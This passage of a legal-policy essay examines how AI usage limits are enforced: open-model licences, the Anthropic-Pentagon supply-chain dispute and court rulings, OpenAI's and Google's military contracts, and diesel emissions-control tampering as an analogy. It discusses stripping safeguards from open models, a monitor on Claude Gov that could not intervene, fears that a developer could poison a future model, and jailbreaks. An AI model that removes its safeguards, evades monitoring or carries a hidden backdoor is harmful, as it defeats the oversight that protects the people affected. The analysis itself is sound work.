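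A win for the Conservancy would give C's colleague an argument against B. She could say that A's ban on versions without safeguards was meant to protect people like her, and that B broke it. She would still have to show that C could not easily have made the pictures with another model. A could also defeat her claim in advance by including a clause, common in commercial contracts, that only the parties may enforce the agreement. And a judgment from one Californian trial court would not bind other courts.

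The Conservancy wants the code more than money, and Baker Botts thinks the Conservancy may have trouble proving financial loss. The court could order Vizio to hand over the code. A comparable order in the colleague's favor might make B take the model down, but it could not undo the pictures already made.

### The dispute over relying on these terms

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images that its licence forbade. No such suit has come to light in 2025 or 2026. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements.

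The nearest case is Microsoft's suit, made public in January 2025, against a group that had used stolen customer keys to generate harmful images with Azure OpenAI, a hosted service. Microsoft relied mainly on laws against computer fraud, racketeering and the evasion of technical protections, which gave it claims against people who had never accepted its terms. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that "undress" people in photographs, relying on California's law on unfair business practices rather than a licence.

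AI companies can afford lawyers, but Henderson and Lemley suggest that they would make unsympathetic plaintiffs, which may explain the lack of suits. Many of them collected their training data from websites whose terms forbade it. A company that sues over its own terms also risks setting an unfavourable precedent. However, that precedent could help the company if a website sued it for scraping, so a developer may prefer to leave the law unsettled.

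They conclude that lawmakers should ban harmful uses directly rather than rely on licences. A statute binds C whether or not C accepted any terms, and elected representatives rather than a company's lawyers decide what it forbids. Companies also have more reason to enforce their bans on competition than their bans on harassment. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures makes no exception for research, so a term like it can deter a university researcher who wants to test those measures, while someone with bad intentions ignores it.

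In defense of use restrictions, McDuff and colleagues argue that the terms can deter companies without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley partly accept this, and cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people often feel they should keep to a contract even when no court would enforce it. Another argument for use restrictions is that private terms can cover more than American statutes can. The First Amendment stops the government from banning much hate speech, but it doesn't stop a company from refusing to license a model for it.

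A supporter can also fairly say that "unlikely to be enforceable" is a prediction, made before any court has ruled on such a licence, and that *ProCD* is still good law in several parts of the country. Henderson and Lemley allow that some terms might be enforceable against people who accepted them. This gives a developer enough reason to write the terms. It gives developers and lawmakers much less reason to rely on those terms to make publishing the weights safe, because the people most likely to cause harm can get a copy from someone like B.

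### Other legal systems

A has a better argument for ownership in Britain. Its copyright statute protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. It is uncertain whether weights are a kind of work the statute covers and whether they are original enough. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reports that in March 2026 the government proposed removing this protection, which remains in force until Parliament acts.

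Two recent European judgments on weights considered whether a model contains other people's works, but neither decided whether the developer owns the weights. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected the photo agency Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy of its pictures. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

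The European Union has a separate right for databases, which protects investment and doesn't require creativity. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers whether it might cover weights. In 2004, the EU's highest court ruled that the investment must go into collecting or checking existing material, not creating new data. Training creates the weights, so its cost probably would not count. The right also belongs only to makers based in Europe, which would exclude a Californian company like A.

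In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay a small software firm, Entr'Ouvert, more than €600,000 for using its program in breach of the GPL, a free software licence. Entr'Ouvert undoubtedly owned its code, and the terms Orange broke were about sharing it.

English contract law would solve two of A's problems. Since 2015, English courts have enforced an agreed penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract kept. A could argue that preventing abuse is such an interest, even though the abuse costs A nothing. A 1999 statute also lets outsiders enforce a term if the contract says they may, so A could give that right to the people shown in the pictures. They could then sue B, who accepted the licence, but would have no contract claim against C.

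## Usage limits in contracts with the military and between companies

A developer who publishes a model rarely knows who will use it or whether they accepted the licence. A contract with one large customer avoids this problem, because both sides have signed it and can afford lawyers. But a use restriction in such a contract protects people only if someone with the right to object learns of a breach and still wants to object.

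### DeepMind's ban on military use

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, the sellers reportedly insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, described this condition in later interviews, but neither company published the contract.

DeepMind's sellers were the obvious people to enforce the limit on military use, but the investors among them had taken Google's money and left, and the founders now worked for Google. DeepMind could hardly sue its owner. A former shareholder who sued would have had trouble proving any loss, because a military contract signed by Google would not have cost them money. A developer who gives a model away has the same difficulty proving loss.

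In 2018, after employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The principles covered the whole company, but Google could change them without anyone's consent. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, which made it hard to tell which technology was DeepMind's. TIME reported in 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. The employees could only ask, because they were not parties to DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google. Google removed both exclusions from its principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

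### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology. These rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built AGI. The exclusion was supposed to keep the most powerful systems out of an investor's control.

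The clause also meant that Microsoft, which later invested billions more, could lose access because of a decision by OpenAI's board. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That is a poor test for a safety clause, because a system could be dangerous long before it earned that much.

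Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal in October 2025, and the AGI clause lost most of its protective effect. A panel of independent experts must now confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after such a declaration.

OpenAI had a reason to agree because it wanted Microsoft's support for its restructuring. The public, which the clause was meant to benefit, had no contractual right to object. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected because they oversee charities, but they negotiated conditions and let the restructuring go ahead.

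In both cases, the people who had asked for the limit later had reasons to drop it. Anthropic refused when its largest potential customer demanded that it drop its limits.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on other contractors' platforms. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

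The military version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not seem to have objected to these bans at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

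That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

American agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. Suppose an agency buys these records for a whole city and asks an AI model to find everyone who attended a particular protest and work out where each of them lives. The model could do in hours what might take a team of analysts months. A lawful-use term would let the agency go ahead unless a statute or a court forbade it. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would rule it out even if it were legal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

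He objected to autonomous weapons because, he argued, Claude was not yet reliable enough for the work, given the harm a mistake might cause. That objection might not apply to a later model, whereas his objection to surveillance would become stronger as models improved.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage limits.

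Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. Formal notices followed on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

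Anthropic feared that the measures, if they remained in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Use restrictions normally depend on penalizing whoever breaks them, but here the customer could impose a far larger penalty on the supplier for insisting on them.

### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic restricts Claude through training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, and a usage policy. It trains Claude to refuse particular tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, as the federal appeals court in Washington described in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The safeguards monitor the running model for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene.

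Claude Gov had a much weaker version of the second. Its monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The only remaining limit was the usage policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used the model.

Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it could not control how the military used Claude, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The evidence before Judge Lin supported this. Once a Claude model is on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read the prompts. The model does not change by itself either. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

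Michael first claimed in court papers that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government came to argue that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. This resembles Anderson's worry about a trap door left by the builder, which testing might well miss. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier on this point than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

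The appeals court nevertheless thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. The government repeatedly cited one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

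Anthropic's statement about the model after delivery is compatible with the court's finding about the model before delivery. Before delivery, Anthropic could try to train Claude to refuse uses that a contract term prohibits, but this would have been a clumsy way to enforce these two limits. A program might send Claude a photograph with the question "Does this show a missile launcher?" The contract allows this if the answer is for an analyst's report, but not if it goes straight to a weapon that fires without human approval. Claude would receive the same photograph and question in both cases, so a refusal broad enough to prevent the weapon's use would also block the analyst's request.

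The military could therefore probably have broken either limit without modifying the model, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon fought so hard over them. One reason may be that large organisations try to keep to their contracts, as McDuff and colleagues argue about licences. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission, in real time, if it wanted an exception. An officer who believed the contract required that call might lose time during an attack, even though the software would have worked without it. The dispute was also political, because Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say over military operations, whatever its practical effect.

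### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In March, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's database entry on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

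| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the statute is aimed at | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Inadequate, because the penalty came first | Adequate, because the company could respond afterwards |
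| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The courts disagreed partly because their statutes are worded differently. Judge Lin read hers as aimed at covert attacks, such as malicious code, and thought that openly insisting on a contract term was not such an attack. The statute before the majority in Washington does not contain the word "adversary". According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter.

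The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. An Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the resulting dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and that before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

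The majority's reading of the statute is very broad, because every company that trains an AI model or maintains software arranges how its product behaves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a haulage firm that won't send drivers into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. The majority might answer that Anthropic's case involved more than the ability to change a product, since the company had announced uses it would not accept and its model had refused government tasks before. Courts also tend to defer to the military on such questions, and the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter a model was weak, and the government had continued to work with the company. Judge Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

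Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to keep a customer who rejects its terms. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from anyone, but she protected Anthropic's freedom to argue for its limits without a punishment that affected the rest of its business.

The government had two designations, so it needed to win only one case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thought the court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's article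 appeared.

Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms rule out weapons development and the management of battles, although weapons developers are the Pentagon's main suppliers. He describes wider restrictions than the two in the court record. The article also repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The exclusion did not immediately end the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the two limits do not seem to have prevented its use in a war.

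### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic was excluded. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract and describes the rest. OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against using its technology for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work.

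The quoted text allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". One clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. If the Pentagon's policy allows a weapon to choose its targets without a person's approval, the clause does too. Anthropic's limit applied whether or not another rule required human control.

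OpenAI says later changes in the law won't matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the 2023 version applies. But the ban refers to any law, regulation or policy that requires human control, without giving a date. Another clause in the full contract may settle the point, but OpenAI has not published one.

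The original text on surveillance was also weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constraint was enough. On 2 March, after further talks, OpenAI published two additional sentences that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through personal data that the government has bought. This appears to cover the agency with the phone records from the protest, and more clearly than a general promise to obey the law would. However, the first new sentence still starts with "Consistent with applicable laws", and "intentionally" could exclude a search for foreigners that also picks up Americans.

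OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The quoted contract language does not include this restriction.

OpenAI's agreement looks technically stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps the model in the cloud, where it runs and updates its own filters, and says it has not supplied a version without safety training. Its engineers with security clearances work with the military, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that companies had less protection when they loosened their safeguards and relied on usage policies. Judge Lin's account of Claude Gov, whose monitor could neither intervene nor report to Anthropic, supports that criticism.

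But the published contract wording doesn't specify what the filters may do. If a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful, the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses, and OpenAI could cite its control of the filters. The quoted clauses don't settle who would prevail. They also don't specify whether the researchers in the loop can stop anything or only report it, or whom they may tell if the information is classified.

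OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under this agreement, because such weapons would need a model on the device itself. A drone that loses its radio link in battle could not rely on a distant server, but this obstacle does not rule out every autonomous weapon. The appeals court described an autonomous attack as one in which the model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon. With a good connection, a model in the cloud could carry out all three steps for a slower weapon, or choose targets in advance, and the contract terms and filters would then have to prevent it.

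OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it, but that it doesn't expect a breach. OpenAI controls the servers, so it could carry out this threat more easily than Anthropic could have, since Anthropic had no means of withdrawing a model already on military systems. But terminating the agreement might ruin OpenAI. If it cut off the armed forces in wartime, it would have to expect at least the treatment Anthropic received for refusing to sign. OpenAI seems much more likely to object privately or adjust a filter.

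In an internal memo that The Information published and the district court quoted, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor hours after Anthropic lost the same customer, and the published facts do not support so broad a judgement. OpenAI's filters and its control of the servers could be a serious safeguard if the company is willing to use them against the Pentagon's wishes, though its contract gives it weaker grounds for doing so than Anthropic's did.

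The majority's ruling in Anthropic's case is also hard to reconcile with this agreement. If "manipulate" means to operate or control, then OpenAI, which can change its filters at any moment, has more power to manipulate its product than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to all lawful uses. That suggests the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's refusal to do the same than to its technical ability to interfere.

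### Google's agreement and the lawful-use clauses

The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. According to the report, the contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

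Google has not published the text, so the scope of that last duty is unknown. If the report is accurate, the customer can require the provider to loosen its own safeguards. The provider still makes the change and might argue about how to do it, but it has given up the main advantage of running the filters itself. Saying the models are "not intended" for certain uses is also weaker than promising not to use them that way. Google's models now come from Google DeepMind, a merged laboratory that includes DeepMind, whose founders had asked for a ban on military use twelve years earlier.

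Hegseth's January order makes such terms standard for Pentagon purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the rest of the federal government, proposed a similar clause in March 2026. Under the draft, suppliers would license their AI to the government for any lawful purpose, and the systems could not refuse a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. The clause would therefore apply to refusals built into the model or its filters as well as to the usage policy. A supplier might have to maintain a separate version for the government, as Anthropic already did with Claude Gov.

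These clauses have their effect at the point of sale, because a company that wants to keep a limit has to give up the contract, and its competitors can take the business by accepting the standard term. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

Government terms also pass down the supply chain far better than the restrictions in AI licences, which most programs using a model never mention. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that two standard federal clauses may require contractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report that use and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Subcontractors may face the same duties. Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude within weeks of the February announcement. Unlike the developer of a free model, the government pays the companies it wants to bind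 and can stop paying them.

### The supplier's veto and the right to refuse

The Pentagon's case rests on the principle that a government hands over part of a public responsibility when it lets a supplier decide which lawful operations may go ahead. Many people who dislike the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would accept that principle. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off the money, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, because an operation might depend on a dozen companies with different policies. It would be worst in an emergency, when an officer can't wait for a company to interpret its own terms.

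Anthropic's case also relies on the principle that a manufacturer can say what its product cannot safely do without interfering in military command, as when an aircraft maker refuses to certify an aeroplane for weather it cannot survive. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected that the product would not work well enough. The objection to mass surveillance is partly technical, since Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it is mainly a judgement about what a government should be able to do to its citizens, on which an AI company has no special expertise.

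The two principles can coexist when there are several good suppliers. Anthropic can decline the work and the Pentagon can buy from someone else, so both keep their freedom. They conflict when one company has something the military cannot get elsewhere. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes most sense in that situation, though he also told Anthropic he had many alternatives. The principles also conflict if a supplier refuses after the military has come to depend on its product. That is a good reason to settle usage limits before the contract begins and to agree on a period for replacing the product.

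The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out of subcontractors' work. Judge Lin found that the memo justifying the designation did not mention this concern, and she pointed to existing rules that seemed able to address it. Ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with, would have given the Pentagon control over its own operations without threatening the company's sales to other customers.

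It would not have protected anyone from the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. When a supplier withdraws, its limits no longer apply, and the people targeted by a weapon or monitored by a surveillance program then depend on the terms the next supplier accepted, which they are unlikely to know. A protester whose movements an agency has reconstructed from phone records is not a party to OpenAI's or Google's contract, and would have to look to the Constitution or a statute for protection.

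## Laws that bind the person who modifies a system

A statute could protect the protester without anyone signing it. It applies to everyone under the legislature's authority, including people like C, who downloaded a stripped image model and never saw its licence. A public authority enforces the statute and doesn't have to prove that it lost money, which a developer suing over a licence might have to do. The authority can often demand a company's records, and under a criminal statute it can ask for a prison sentence. But it chooses which breaches to pursue, and that choice can change when the government changes.

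Some statutes forbid removing a safeguard even if no harm follows, and others forbid a particular harm no matter which system someone used to cause it. AI laws of either kind are too new to have much of a record, but American law has dealt for half a century with people who disable the pollution controls on their vehicles.

### Diesel pickups without their emission controls

A modern diesel pickup cleans its exhaust with filters and catalysts, and software in the engine's computer manages them and reports faults. The US Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling these controls after the truck is sold. It also prohibits making, selling or installing parts that serve mainly to defeat the controls, if the person knows or should know what the parts are for.

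Mechanics call the complete removal of a truck's emissions controls a "delete". It nearly always requires a "tune", a file that reprograms the engine's computer so that the truck runs without the controls and shows no warning light. Some owners do this to avoid the cost of maintaining the controls, and others to get more power or better mileage.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, counted the deletes it found in about five years of civil investigations. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) puts the total at more than 550,000 between 2009 and 2019, or about 15% of the diesel pickups in the same weight class that originally came with emissions controls.

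The investigators worked from sales records. They counted one truck for each tune sold, because the makers of tunes lock each copy to a single vehicle, typically by its identification number. (The companies that sold a way around the truck makers' controls had taken care to protect their own product.) For some tunes they had records only from distributors, so they assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of all sales and calculated

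estimated sales = recorded sales ÷ assumed share

With 10,000 recorded sales, the estimate would be 40,000 at the lowest market share and about 13,300 at the highest. Records confirmed 352,109 deleted trucks, and this calculation raised the total to 557,478. More than a third of the estimate therefore depends on rough guesses about market share.

The true number could be higher, because the investigators had no sales data for 12 known product lines and left out heavier trucks and any truck that had kept some of its controls. Some buyers, though, may never have installed their tunes. The EPA warned that the figure was not an estimate of tampering nationwide. The confirmed trucks alone made up 9% of the comparable fleet, a large share given that federal law forbids tampering.

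In tests, trucks with their emissions controls removed emitted on average 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as trucks with working controls, depending on how the testers drove them. The EPA calculated that the removals would pollute the air as much as adding 9 million pickups with working controls. About half the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners had the controls removed, so the expense of replacing worn-out parts is unlikely to explain most of the removals.

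### Penalties for the sellers

In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for an individual was $4,819 for each act of tampering, but the EPA seldom pursued individuals. It concentrated on manufacturers, sellers, commercial fleets and repair shops, which made sense because one company's invoices can account for thousands of trucks. So the chance of a sanction for a private owner, q in the condition g > c + qF, was close to zero.

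EPA made these parts a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 completed civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $323,000 per case, and 17 criminal cases that led to a total of 54 months in prison.

The penalties look smaller relative to sales. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) describes the case of Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina, whom the authorities connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices, the legal term for such parts. Rudolf and his company faced $7 million in civil penalties and $3 million in criminal fines. The maximum civil penalty was $4,819 per device, but the total came to less than $40 per device, which a seller could probably recover by raising the price.

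Matt Geouge, also of North Carolina, kept selling after the EPA warned him in 2015 and sold over 14,000 devices. He had to pay a civil penalty of $1.3 million, or about $93 a device, and was sentenced to a year in prison. The threat of prison was probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, because a seller can't pass a prison sentence on to customers. The Justice Department has now withdrawn that threat.

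### The retreat from enforcement

The EPA had already lowered the priority of these cases before the change of president in 2025. In *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*, SEMA News, from the trade association for vehicle parts, welcomed the absence of defeat devices from the agency's priorities for 2024 to 2027. The agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2023), had also been unhappy with the programme. It made five recommendations, and the enforcement office disagreed with three of them.

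In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months for disabling emissions controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop every pending criminal case over defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The department relied on an argument from a defendant's appeal, that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. The EPA's career lawyers disagreed, arguing in an internal memo that Congress wanted vehicles to meet emissions standards in everyday use as well as on the day of sale.

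Trump pardoned nine more people in July, including Rudolf and Geouge, and described their crimes as "fixing their car". Guillén points out that the EPA began its campaign against tampering during Trump's first term.

Civil penalties are still available. The Justice Department promised to seek them "when appropriate", in a statement quoted in Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. But it may not do so often. PEER's *DOJ Ends Criminal Prosecutions of Vehicle Emissions Defeat Devices* reports that an environmental watchdog group counted 71 settlements the department filed in court in EPA-referred cases during President Biden's first year, and 15 during the first year of Trump's second term. Only one of the 15 was under the Clean Air Act.

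The rules on repair have changed much less. Trump issued a "Freedom to Fix" memorandum on 29 June 2026, and the EPA issued guidance two days later. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the memorandum and guidance add little. Since 1974 the EPA has allowed repairs when the person has a reasonable basis for believing that emissions won't rise, and its 2020 policy already implied that people who fix their own vehicles were not an enforcement priority.

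A proposal the EPA published in July could matter more, because it would weaken a safeguard built into the trucks. Many diesels need a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and their software cuts engine power if the tank runs dry. Wolfe (2026) reported in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule* that the EPA proposed ending these power cuts. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight environmental groups object that drivers would then have no strong reason to refill the tank. They calculate that total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could rise by as much as 38% by 2055 if only 2% of those vehicles ran without the fluid. The groups oppose the proposal and chose the 2% themselves, but their estimate is plausible because an engine can pollute up to 100 times as much without the fluid.

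### How far the comparison with AI goes

A law against tampering with AI safeguards could also focus on suppliers. About a thousand accounts produced the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, while far more people may have downloaded them. But these suppliers may be harder to trace than the sellers of tunes, who charged money and so left invoices for the EPA to find. Most publishers of uncensored models give them away, often under a pseudonym, and may live in another country.

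The Clean Air Act also protects controls that the government already required. Regulators set an emission standard, manufacturers certify that their trucks meet it, and an inspector can compare a truck with its certified design. Few laws, however, require a language model to refuse anything. A legislature that wanted to forbid the removal of refusals would have to decide which refusals to protect. Otherwise the law would make it a crime to undo any limit a developer chose, including one that only protected the developer's sales.

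Modifications are also easier to detect in trucks than in AI models. Trucks carry number plates, some states inspect them regularly, and a tester can measure their exhaust. Nobody registers copies of a model, and a copy on a private computer produces nothing that an inspector could measure from outside.

The most important difference is how much the harm depends on the number of people who break the law. Preventing half the deletes prevents roughly half the extra pollution, so even a poorly enforced law does some good. The same may be true of fake nude pictures, since fewer people with the tools probably means fewer victims. It's much less true of instructions for making a pathogen, because one malicious person with a capable model might be enough to cause the harm.

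### Laws against breaking technical locks

American law protects some safeguards whatever their purpose. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. According to a summary by the Office, circumvention includes decrypting a work, or removing or disabling its protection, without the owner's permission. A separate ban covers making and supplying circumvention tools.

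This gives little protection to a refusal in an open-weight model. The publisher has already given everyone access to the weights, so someone who fine-tunes them hasn't broken into anything. A lock like the one on the hospital's encrypted model is different, because the machine releases the weights only to an approved program. A hospital developer who extracted the key would be decrypting a work without permission, if copyright covers the contents. It is doubtful that copyright covers the weights, but it would normally cover the accompanying software.

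Courts have disagreed about whether breaking a digital lock is illegal when it leads to no copyright infringement. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled for the maker of a replacement garage-door remote because opening your own garage door doesn't infringe copyright. The federal appeals court for the western states later rejected that approach in *MDY v. Blizzard*, holding that section 1201 protects against unauthorized access even without infringement. In those states, an AI company could therefore have a claim against someone who broke its lock, even if it had no claim over what they did with the model.

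Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from the ban on circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reports that the Librarian accepted over two dozen proposed exemptions that year. A request from researchers who wanted to test the trustworthiness of AI systems failed. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official explaining that the request was "not within the scope of 1201".

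The researchers' main problem was that AI companies could close their accounts. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, concluded that this problem came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201, the law against breaking digital locks. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the decision as partly favorable to researchers, because the Office also said that using jailbreak prompts does not by itself violate section 1201. That reasoning protects honest researchers, but also anyone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for making a virus.

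### The case against locks

A lock that stops people from removing a safeguard also stops them from repairing the machine. In February 2026 the EPA said that prominent equipment makers had for years treated the ban on tampering as a reason to withhold repair tools from the public. A farmer whose tractor broke down at harvest might have to wait for an authorised dealer. The agency's guidance confirmed that owners may take an engine out of its certified state to repair it, as long as they return it to that state before using it again.

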